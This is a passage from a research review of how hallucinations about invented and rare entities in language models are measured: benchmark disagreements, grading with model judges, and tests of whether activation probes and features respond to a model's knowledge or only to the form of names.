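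The models also abstained in similar ways on invented and rare concepts. Jung and Gonen sorted abstentions into five types, such as admitting uncertainty, asking for context and suggesting a typo. They then measured how much the mix of types differed between kinds of concept, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

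Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) seem to disagree in *HalluHard*, where models abstained more often on invented items and hallucinated more often on obscure real ones. They asked models about artworks and research papers, using the same question templates for the real and invented items, with 50 questions in each group. The real artworks came from lesser-known artists in local galleries, and the real papers had fewer than 50 citations.

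Both results can hold because a correlation measures how rates move together across settings, not how high they are. Suppose three models abstain on 90%, 70% and 50% of invented names and on 60%, 40% and 20% of rare ones. The correlation is 1, yet every model abstains 30 points more often on the invented names. Invented names could therefore help predict which models fabricate more about rare subjects while understating how often they do.

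Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure real item leaves enough traces in the training data to prompt a guess, but too few for the guess to be right. An invented item leaves no consistent trace. If that is correct, models abstain more on invented items because they detect a real difference in what they have learned.

Surface cues could produce the same gap. The shared templates keep the question wording constant but don't control the form of the names. One real paper in their examples has an 18-word title about the "demographic and serological characteristics" of plasma donors, while an invented one is called "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials". The invented artwork title "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" sounds grander than the real "Surface 6". A form-only classifier might separate such titles easily. To decide between the explanations, a tester would have to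 match invented names to rare real ones on form and see whether the gap remains.

Testers therefore need both common and rare real names. Common names show whether a model answers when it has the information, and matched rare names show whether it is only reacting to unfamiliar strings. The model may have no information about a rare name, in which case abstaining isn't necessarily a mistake, so testers should score the two groups separately.

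The questions also have to make sense for the real names. When models abstained on common concepts, they often acknowledged that the concept existed but replied that the question didn't apply, as a model might reasonably do if asked where an abstract term was discovered. Counting these replies as excessive caution would lower d′ unfairly. d′ counts only whether the model answered, not whether its answers about real names are correct.

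### Grading the answers

Most testers use another language model as the judge because they have thousands of answers to mark. Jung and Gonen used Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked it against four people on 120 answers. For each person in turn, they compared how well that person and the judge agreed with the other three. The judge did at least as well as the person in all four comparisons, with an allowance of 15 percentage points for being cheaper. Lu and colleagues used the same judge, and its labels matched human ones on all 200 answers they checked. Even marking answers with a list of stock phrases, such as "I do not have information", gave the same result as the judge on 96.4% of 24,000 answers.

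That agreement depends on a clear rule for what counts as abstaining, and the rules differ. Lu and colleagues count "I am not sure, but his name might be John" as a hallucination because it offers a specific name, while Jung and Gonen's judge counts an answer as an abstention if it expresses enough uncertainty. Jung and Gonen also count a reply as an abstention if it declines to give a date but treats the invented thing as real. HalluLens would count that reply as accepting the invented thing. Rates from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare even when the names and questions are similar.

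A few judging errors can distort a low hallucination rate. If a judge mislabels 5% of answers in each direction, a true rate of 50% comes out at 50%, but a true rate of 2% comes out at 6.8%. People should therefore check a sample of each model's answers by hand, especially for models that rarely hallucinate. Jung and Gonen's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also graded its own answers, and a human check could show whether it graded them leniently.

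Testers should not tell the judge which names are invented. Jung and Gonen tell their judge that the question concerns "a non-existing term", which would mislead it if it also had to mark answers about real things. To calculate d′, testers need the abstention rates for invented and real names to come from the same judge with the same instructions.

Some answers fit neither label. A model may replace an invented name with a similar real one without saying so, as with "deathinducing excitation", and describe the real thing correctly. In Jung and Gonen's two smaller test sets, 3,656 of the fabricated answers never repeated the invented name exactly, and half of these contained a close variant of it. A judge that first writes down what the answer describes can catch such switches. The tester can then report these answers separately, since they mislead the user but may state true facts.

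Reasoning models sometimes reach the length limit before they finish an answer. At the medium reasoning setting, GPT-OSS 20B finished only 25% of its answers about where invented terms came from. It fabricated in 44% of those finished answers, compared with 73% at the low setting, where it finished nearly every answer. The questions it finished answering at the medium setting may have been easier to reject, so the drop is weak evidence that more reasoning helps.

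False statements inside abstentions are more common than silent switches. Of the 64 abstentions that Jung and Gonen read, 11 (17%) contained a false statement, though with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 28%. If the rate were 17% for a model that abstains on 90% of invented names, about 15% of its answers would be abstentions containing false statements, in addition to the 10% counted as hallucinations.

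To find these statements, testers have to do the fact-checking that invented names were supposed to make unnecessary. Two students working with Fan and colleagues needed about ten hours to check some 120 claims in ten answers about research. An automatic judge with web search agreed with the students 97% of the time on whether a cited source existed, but only 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. A tester could check a random sample of abstentions this way and report the result alongside the hallucination rate.

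Web search also changes what the test measures when the model being tested can use it. Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial chatbots abstain, probably because it finds no matches for the invented name. A low hallucination rate then shows that the chatbot can interpret an empty search, but is weak evidence of what the model has learned. Search helps less with rare things that do exist, because it finds some results for them. On HalluHard's main questions, which mostly concern specialist subjects, 30% of the claims made by Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) were still unsupported with search, down from 60% without it.

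Giving a model the relevant text does not reliably prevent fabrication. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) gave models documents and asked about things that did not exist. With about 32,000 tokens of text, 17 of 35 models fabricated on more than a quarter of these questions, while the best fabricated on 1.2%. With 200,000 tokens, every model tested fabricated on more than 10%. In a similar test from *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% for staying faithful to the documents but invented answers to 30.4% of questions about nonexistent things.

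To measure what a model knows, testers should turn search off and supply no documents. To measure how a product behaves, they should leave search on and record which answers used it. They also need to keep the list of names offline, or a search may find the benchmark itself.

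## Testing whether a detector responds to knowledge

Changing the instructions can cut a model's hallucination rate from 87% to zero, so its answers are an unreliable guide to what it has stored. Researchers therefore also look for signs of knowledge in the model's activations, which they can read before it generates any text. But a detector built from activations can still depend on the form of an entity's name. The most convincing tests keep the name the same and change what the model has learned about the entity.

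### Features for known and unknown names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) searched Google's Gemma 2 models for internal signs that a name is familiar. It used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a list of thousands. Each direction is called a feature, and a feature fires when the sum includes it.

They took about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the models for facts about each, such as a birthplace or a director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest. The "unknown" entities were therefore real things that the model could not answer questions about.

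For each kind of entity, they scored a feature by taking the share of unknown names on which it fired and subtracting the share of known names on which it fired. To find a feature that worked for all four kinds, they compared each feature's lowest score and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. A feature that scored 0.9 on films but 0.2 on cities would be ranked below one that scored 0.5 on all four kinds. The chosen feature also fired on an invented player called Wilson Brown, on "Michael Joordan" and on the film title "20 Angry Men". They chose a "known" feature in the same way.

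They then steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction d to its activations x:

x_new = x + αd

Adding the unknown feature made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. Removing the feature's direction from the model's weights made it refuse much less often. The model originally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the researchers added the known feature. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known feature did not reduce refusals. The added vectors were also very large, about twice the size of the activations in the Gemma models.

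Steering shows that the features influence refusal, but it doesn't show what normally activates them. They could be responding to missing knowledge or to a rare-looking name.

Using real entities for both groups ensures that the unknown names carry no traces of a name generator. But names known to the model tend to be more common than unknown ones, so the two groups still differ in form.

Ferrando and colleagues considered a similar objection, that the features merely track how predictable each token is. In ordinary web text, they found correlations of at most 0.07 between the features and the predictability of the tokens, and took this as evidence against the objection. However, a feature that rarely fires can hardly produce a high correlation. If we treat it as simply on or off, the correlation is

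r = D √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of tokens on which it fires and D is the difference in average predictability between those tokens and the rest, in standard deviations. The known feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on 0.6% of tokens and had a correlation of 0.067, which implies a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. That is large. The unknown feature's correlation was zero, so the objection has little force there. Even for the known feature, the difference may be a result of knowledge, since a model that recognises a name can predict how it ends.

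### A perfect score on obviously invented names

Galeone and colleagues report a perfect score for their probe on 100 questions, half of them about invented things such as Norlandia. They trained the probe on 99 questions at a time and tested it on the one left out. This prevents the probe from memorising the test question, but the 49 other invented names in the training data were just as obviously invented, so the probe could have learned to recognise names that look invented.

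They also tried much simpler signals. A single neuron in layer 15 classified the items with 88% accuracy, only five percentage points better than the magnitude of the input embedding. Because that magnitude is a single number, a probe trained on all 2,304 numbers in the embedding would be a fairer baseline for the later layers, and might come closer to a perfect score.

The questions may have contained a second cue. When Galeone and colleagues subtracted the average activations for real items from those for invented ones, the resulting direction also separated the two groups perfectly. But it promoted a mixture of words, which the researchers attribute to differences in prompt structure.

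They answer the charge of superficiality by citing an AUROC of 0.993 for distinguishing common from obscure real entities, using a single attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. But people write about France far more often than about Nauru, one of the obscure countries in their questions, and matching the wording of the questions does not remove this difference in frequency.

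*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* provides a better test, because it compares three groups: 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes. Its main detector measures how far activity is concentrated in a few neurons. If neuron i has activation aᵢ, its share of the activity is pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ², and the concentration is

Σ pᵢ²

Four equally active neurons give 4 × (1/4)² = 0.25, and a single active neuron gives 1. The study also calculated the entropy of these shares and reported whichever measure did better. It measured both at the end of the question instead of at the name, to reduce the direct effect of rare tokens. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four Polish models.

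| Athletes compared | Concentration or entropy | Probe | Number of tokens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.61–0.68 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.69 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.82–0.91 | 0.52–0.64 |

The second row supports Galeone and colleagues. Real names alone give near-perfect separation, even under a tokenizer where token count scores only 0.52. The third row is harder to explain, because its scores would be close to 0.5 if the detectors responded only to familiarity and the models were equally unfamiliar with obscure and invented athletes.

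Choosing the best layer explains part of the excess. When the study shuffled the labels of the famous and invented athletes and chose the best layer again each time, one shuffle in 20 gave a score above about 0.70 for concentration or entropy, and above 0.72 to 0.74 for the probe. The lowest score in the third row could therefore be due to chance, but 0.82 is too high for that. In the larger models, the detector must be using either the form of the names or some slight knowledge of the obscure athletes.

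The study treats the third row as an upper limit on how much the form of the names contributes to the result in the first row. The third row doesn't establish that limit, because the famous names differed more in form from the invented ones than the obscure names did. Under the tokenizer of the two smaller models, token count alone gave 0.68 for famous against invented athletes but 0.52 for obscure against invented ones.

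The results also show that recognising a name is different from knowing facts about the person. The smallest model's activations separated famous from invented athletes with an AUROC of 0.95. Yet the model got all five answers right for none of the famous athletes under strict marking, and for only six under lenient marking. The largest model did so for 19 and 33 athletes respectively, but its AUROC was almost the same, at 0.97. The detector seems to respond to the model having seen a name often, which can happen long before the model has reliable facts about the person.

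The models rarely acted on this signal. In 2,520 answers about the three groups of athletes, they refused twice and hedged once. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, but refusal was still possible. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B refused all five times for 24 of the 42 invented athletes, 28 of the obscure ones and 7 of the famous ones.

### Making surface cues misleading

A detector that relies on form should score below 0.5 on inverted pairs, while one that relies on knowledge should stay above 0.5. Galeone and colleagues have a small set of this kind, with ten real things that sound invented, such as Vanuatu, and 30 invented things with more plausible names, such as the Treaty of Valmora. They used the set to test steering but report no detector scores for it.

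Running the existing probe on these questions would be easy, but with 10 real and 30 invented items, chance alone can produce an AUROC anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.71. A conclusive test needs a couple of hundred inverted pairs that are kept out of the probe's training data.

The model also has to know the real names. Gemma 2-2B correctly answered only six of the ten questions about things like Vanuatu, and a detector may be right to give the other four a low score. Testers could follow Ferrando and colleagues and keep only real names for which the model gets at least two facts right.

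Reducing a cue is a weaker test than reversing it, but it can still be informative. In *Same Entity, Different Script*, Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026) reduced a cue in a related task. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B whether two names belonged to the same person, as a birth name and a pseudonym might. The names were in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. A classifier using five measures of resemblance between the names did as well as a probe on the model's activations.

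They then replaced the non-matching pairs with ones whose names were about as similar as those in the matching pairs, and retrained both classifiers. The table shows the average of the accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs.

| | String classifier | Probe, question in Marathi | Probe, question in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 93.3% | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| Pairs matched for similarity | 79.6% | 90.8% | 87.9% |

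The string classifier lost 14 points, while the probe lost 2 or 7, depending on the language of the question. The probe must therefore have used something beyond the five measures, but that could be other aspects of the spelling or the familiarity of the names. Only 25 of the 120 test items had a close match, which helps explain why the string classifier stayed well above 50%. All the names belonged to real people, so the study tests whether a probe can tell real people apart, not whether it can detect invented ones.

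Gopal and colleagues also kept the people the same and changed only the script. With questions in Marathi, Qwen recognised 35% of matching pairs in Latin letters and 8.5% in Devanagari. Much of this failure came from a strict threshold, since adding a constant to the model's score for "yes" raised its average accuracy in Devanagari from 52.5% to 87.9%. Testers could check a detector of invented names in the same way, by writing well-known names in a second script. If the detector's score for a person falls sharply in the second script, it depends on a familiar spelling.

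### Changing how the names are made

A probe may learn the habits of one name generator. To check for this, a tester can train it on names from one method and test it on names from another. The training names might be blended town names like Selderby, and the test names might follow the method of Jung and Gonen, who attach rarer words to a frequent phrase to get names like "Methods in Intelligent Human". It is better to compare methods within one category, with the same real names and questions, because a drop in the score could otherwise come from the change of subject.

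If a probe trained on entities fabricated by one method scores at chance on entities fabricated by another, it learned the quirks of the first method. If its score stays high, those quirks don't explain it, but flaws that both methods share, such as rare word pieces, still could.

The Bielik study shows that question wording can affect a probe's results. Its probes usually worked on kinds of entity they had not been trained on, with average AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.99, but one probe trained on cities scored only 0.64 on athletes. The questions about cities began with the Polish for "What is", and those about people with "Who is". With the same wording for cities and writers, probes trained on writers scored at least 0.999 on cities. Probes trained on cities still scored only 0.82 to 0.98 on writers, so wording did not fully explain the weaker results.

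New names also prevent a detector from succeeding by memorizing names. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked models for the catalogue identifiers of hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and the models sometimes gave identifiers that do not exist. For Qwen 2.5 7B, a classifier given only the identifiers predicted these errors with an AUROC of 0.983. The same identifier could appear in both the training and the test data, so the classifier could learn which ones were fake.

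Li and colleagues then combined the identifiers with other external information, such as the question and the token probabilities. Adding internal activations to this combination raised the AUROC by only 0.002 for Qwen and 0.004 for Llama 3.1 8B. On multiple-choice questions, which left more room for improvement, the gains were 0.029 and 0.060. A detector can therefore score highly on its own while adding almost nothing to the external information.

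### Changing what the model has learned

If the names stay the same and only the model's knowledge changes, the form of the names cannot explain a change in the detector's score. The designs below are proposals, though parts of them appear in published work.

#### Models from before and after

New songs, companies and storms get their names at known times. A tester can give these names, along with matched invented ones, to one model trained before the real names came into use and another trained afterwards. In the made-up result below, a higher score means that the detector treats the name as more familiar.

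| Names | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Came into use between the two models | 0.25 | 0.70 | +0.45 |
| Invented | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

The newer model gives slightly higher scores to everything, so the effect of learning about the new things is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. If the detector responded only to the form of a name, both rows would change by about the same amount. The two models represent names differently, so the tester has to train a separate probe for each model on the same older names.

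Ferrando and colleagues did part of this experiment. They gave their models the titles of 283 songs released after August 2024, which they took as the models' knowledge cutoff.

| Share of song titles | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown feature fired | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known feature fired | 6% | 22% | 13% |

The unknown feature fired much more often, as it should if it responds to a lack of knowledge. But without a later model trained on text about the songs, we can't tell whether the features were responding to missing knowledge or to the wording of the titles. Some titles may also have appeared in the training data with another meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature, which left those titles unclassified.

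Bixonimania, an eye condition that researchers invented and publicised in 2024, would make an interesting addition. Newer models' training data includes text about it, though the disease is still not real. If a detector treats it as more familiar in a newer model, the detector is responding to what was in the training data rather than to whether the disease exists. No detector that relies on activations can do better, because all of a model's information about the world comes from its training.

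#### Models that know different things

Two models of the same age can also know different things. A tester could collect names that model A knows and model B doesn't, and an equal number that B knows and A doesn't. A detector that responds to each model's own knowledge should rank the first group higher in A and the second group higher in B. A detector that relies on the form of the names should rank them in much the same order in both models.

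This would help explain a result from Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers as a model wrote them. On Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe reached an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for a method that compares the meanings of repeated answers. Probes trained on one model also worked on text written by other models, and Obeso and colleagues conclude that the probes capture general patterns of hallucination rather than signals specific to one model.

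Those patterns could be in the text, since hallucinated passages may read differently from accurate ones, or the model that reads the text may have learned which names are real. Testing with names that only one of the models has learned would distinguish between these explanations.

#### Teaching a model some of the names

An experimenter can also control what a model learns. For example, the experimenter could invent four towns called Kelpton, Kelswich, Selpton and Selswich, and teach the model about only Kelpton and Selswich. Each beginning and each ending then occurs once among the taught names and once among the untaught ones, so neither half alone indicates whether the model was taught about that town, and a detector has to recognise the whole name.

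A full experiment might use 400 names built in this way. The experimenter writes several short texts about each of 200 towns, trains the model further on them, and asks questions in new wording to check that it has learned the facts. The experimenter then compares detector scores for the taught and untaught names. With 200 names in each group, an AUROC above about 0.56 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

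A third group could separate familiarity from factual knowledge. The model would see these names equally often, but only in lists of place names that give no other information. Three beginnings and three endings make nine names, which divide evenly among the three groups.

| What the detector responds to | Names in lists, compared with untaught names | Names with facts, compared with names in lists |
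|---|---|---|
| Form | Same | Same |
| Familiarity | Higher | Same |
| Stored facts | Same | Higher |

A real detector may well respond to both familiarity and facts, in which case its scores would rise at each step. If no score changes, the experimenter has to confirm that the model learned the facts before concluding that the detector responds only to form.

Further training can change a model in other ways. Learning about 200 invented towns may make it more likely to accept any similar name, and Galeone and colleagues cite evidence that such training can encourage hallucination by making models forget. Comparing taught and untaught names in the same retrained model removes effects that apply to all the names. A probe trained on the original model may not fit the retrained one, so the experimenter should train a new probe on a separate set of names.

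Knowledge added this late may also differ from knowledge a model gains in its main training. To test a detector on knowledge from main training, testers need models whose training data is public.

#### Counting how often a model has met a name

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts how often each entity had appeared in a model's training text by the time of each saved copy of the model. It adds up alternative names, such as "U.S.A." and "United States". A tester could use such counts to see whether a detector's score for a name rises as the model meets it more often:

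score of name i at time t = aᵢ + bₜ + β log₁₀(1 + countᵢₜ)

Here aᵢ covers everything fixed about the name, including its spelling, and bₜ covers changes that affect all names as training continues. β is the remaining change in score when a name's count grows about tenfold. Suppose one name goes from 9 mentions to 99 between two saved copies and its score rises by 0.30, while another stays at 9 mentions and rises by 0.10. Then β is 0.20. A detector that responds only to a name's form would have a β of zero.

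A positive β shows that the detector responds to exposure, which is not the same as knowing facts. The same paper found that countries with a larger area also appear more often in text, with a correlation of 0.62 between log area and log frequency. A model could often pick the larger of two countries just by choosing the more familiar one.

Counting different kinds of mention in the training data could help test whether a detector responds to knowledge. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* separates mentions of a thing under any name from mentions under one particular name. *LMEnt* (2025) also separates explicit names, such as "Donald Trump", from indirect references, such as "the 47th president" or "he". It found that the form of the mentions, as well as their number, seems to affect what models learn. If a detector's score follows only the count for the exact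 name in the question, the detector is probably responding to a familiar string, but if indirect references raise the score too, it is responding to something about the person.

A count of zero may mean only that the software failed to link a mention to the right entity, so the study of non-verbatim memorisation excluded names with that count. Testers who want to include invented names should also search the text for the exact string.

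A model trained on text without names could serve as another baseline. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes replacing each named entity in the training text with its type and a random code, so that a model learns the language without learning about particular people or places. If a probe on such a model separates real from invented names as well as a probe on an ordinary model does, the form of the names is enough to explain the result. A score near chance would be less informative, because the model has also had little opportunity to learn what real names look like.

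### Looking for stored facts

All these detectors produce a single score. *Contrastive Projection* instead looks for the facts themselves. It runs two similar prompts through a model and subtracts one set of activations from the other, which removes most of what the prompts have in common. It then converts the difference into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

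The prompts for Mount Cook and the invented Mount Silverhorn both described the tallest peak in New Zealand's Southern Alps and stopped just before its height. Phi-2's next-token entropy was 2.14 for Mount Cook and 2.36 for Mount Silverhorn, so its uncertainty barely differed between the real mountain and the invented one.

The subtraction did, but the words it gave for Mount Cook are weak evidence of stored facts. "Climbers" and "Peaks" would suit any mountain, and the third word, "volcano", is wrong. The best evidence in this example is that Phi-2 correctly gave Mount Cook's height as 3,724 metres.

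The paper's examples with scientists are more convincing. When it compared Nikola Tesla with an invented inventor, the words for Tesla included "alternating", as in alternating current, while those for the invented man were mostly fragments of his name. The words for Marie Curie included "radioactive". The prompts mentioned neither alternating current nor radioactivity. The contrast also held when the invented name, Halvard Kessler, had as many tokens as the real one, so token count cannot explain it.

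These are selected examples from several hundred readings, and the words are not stable. In five copies of a small model that differed only in their random starting point, the ten highest-scoring tokens for the same pair of prompts hardly overlapped. Testers could apply the method more rigorously to a few hundred matched real and invented names, giving the resulting words to judges who do not know which names are real. The judges would count only words that are true of the thing named and could not be guessed from the question. They would check the words for each invented name against the facts about its real partner to measure how many matches arise by chance.
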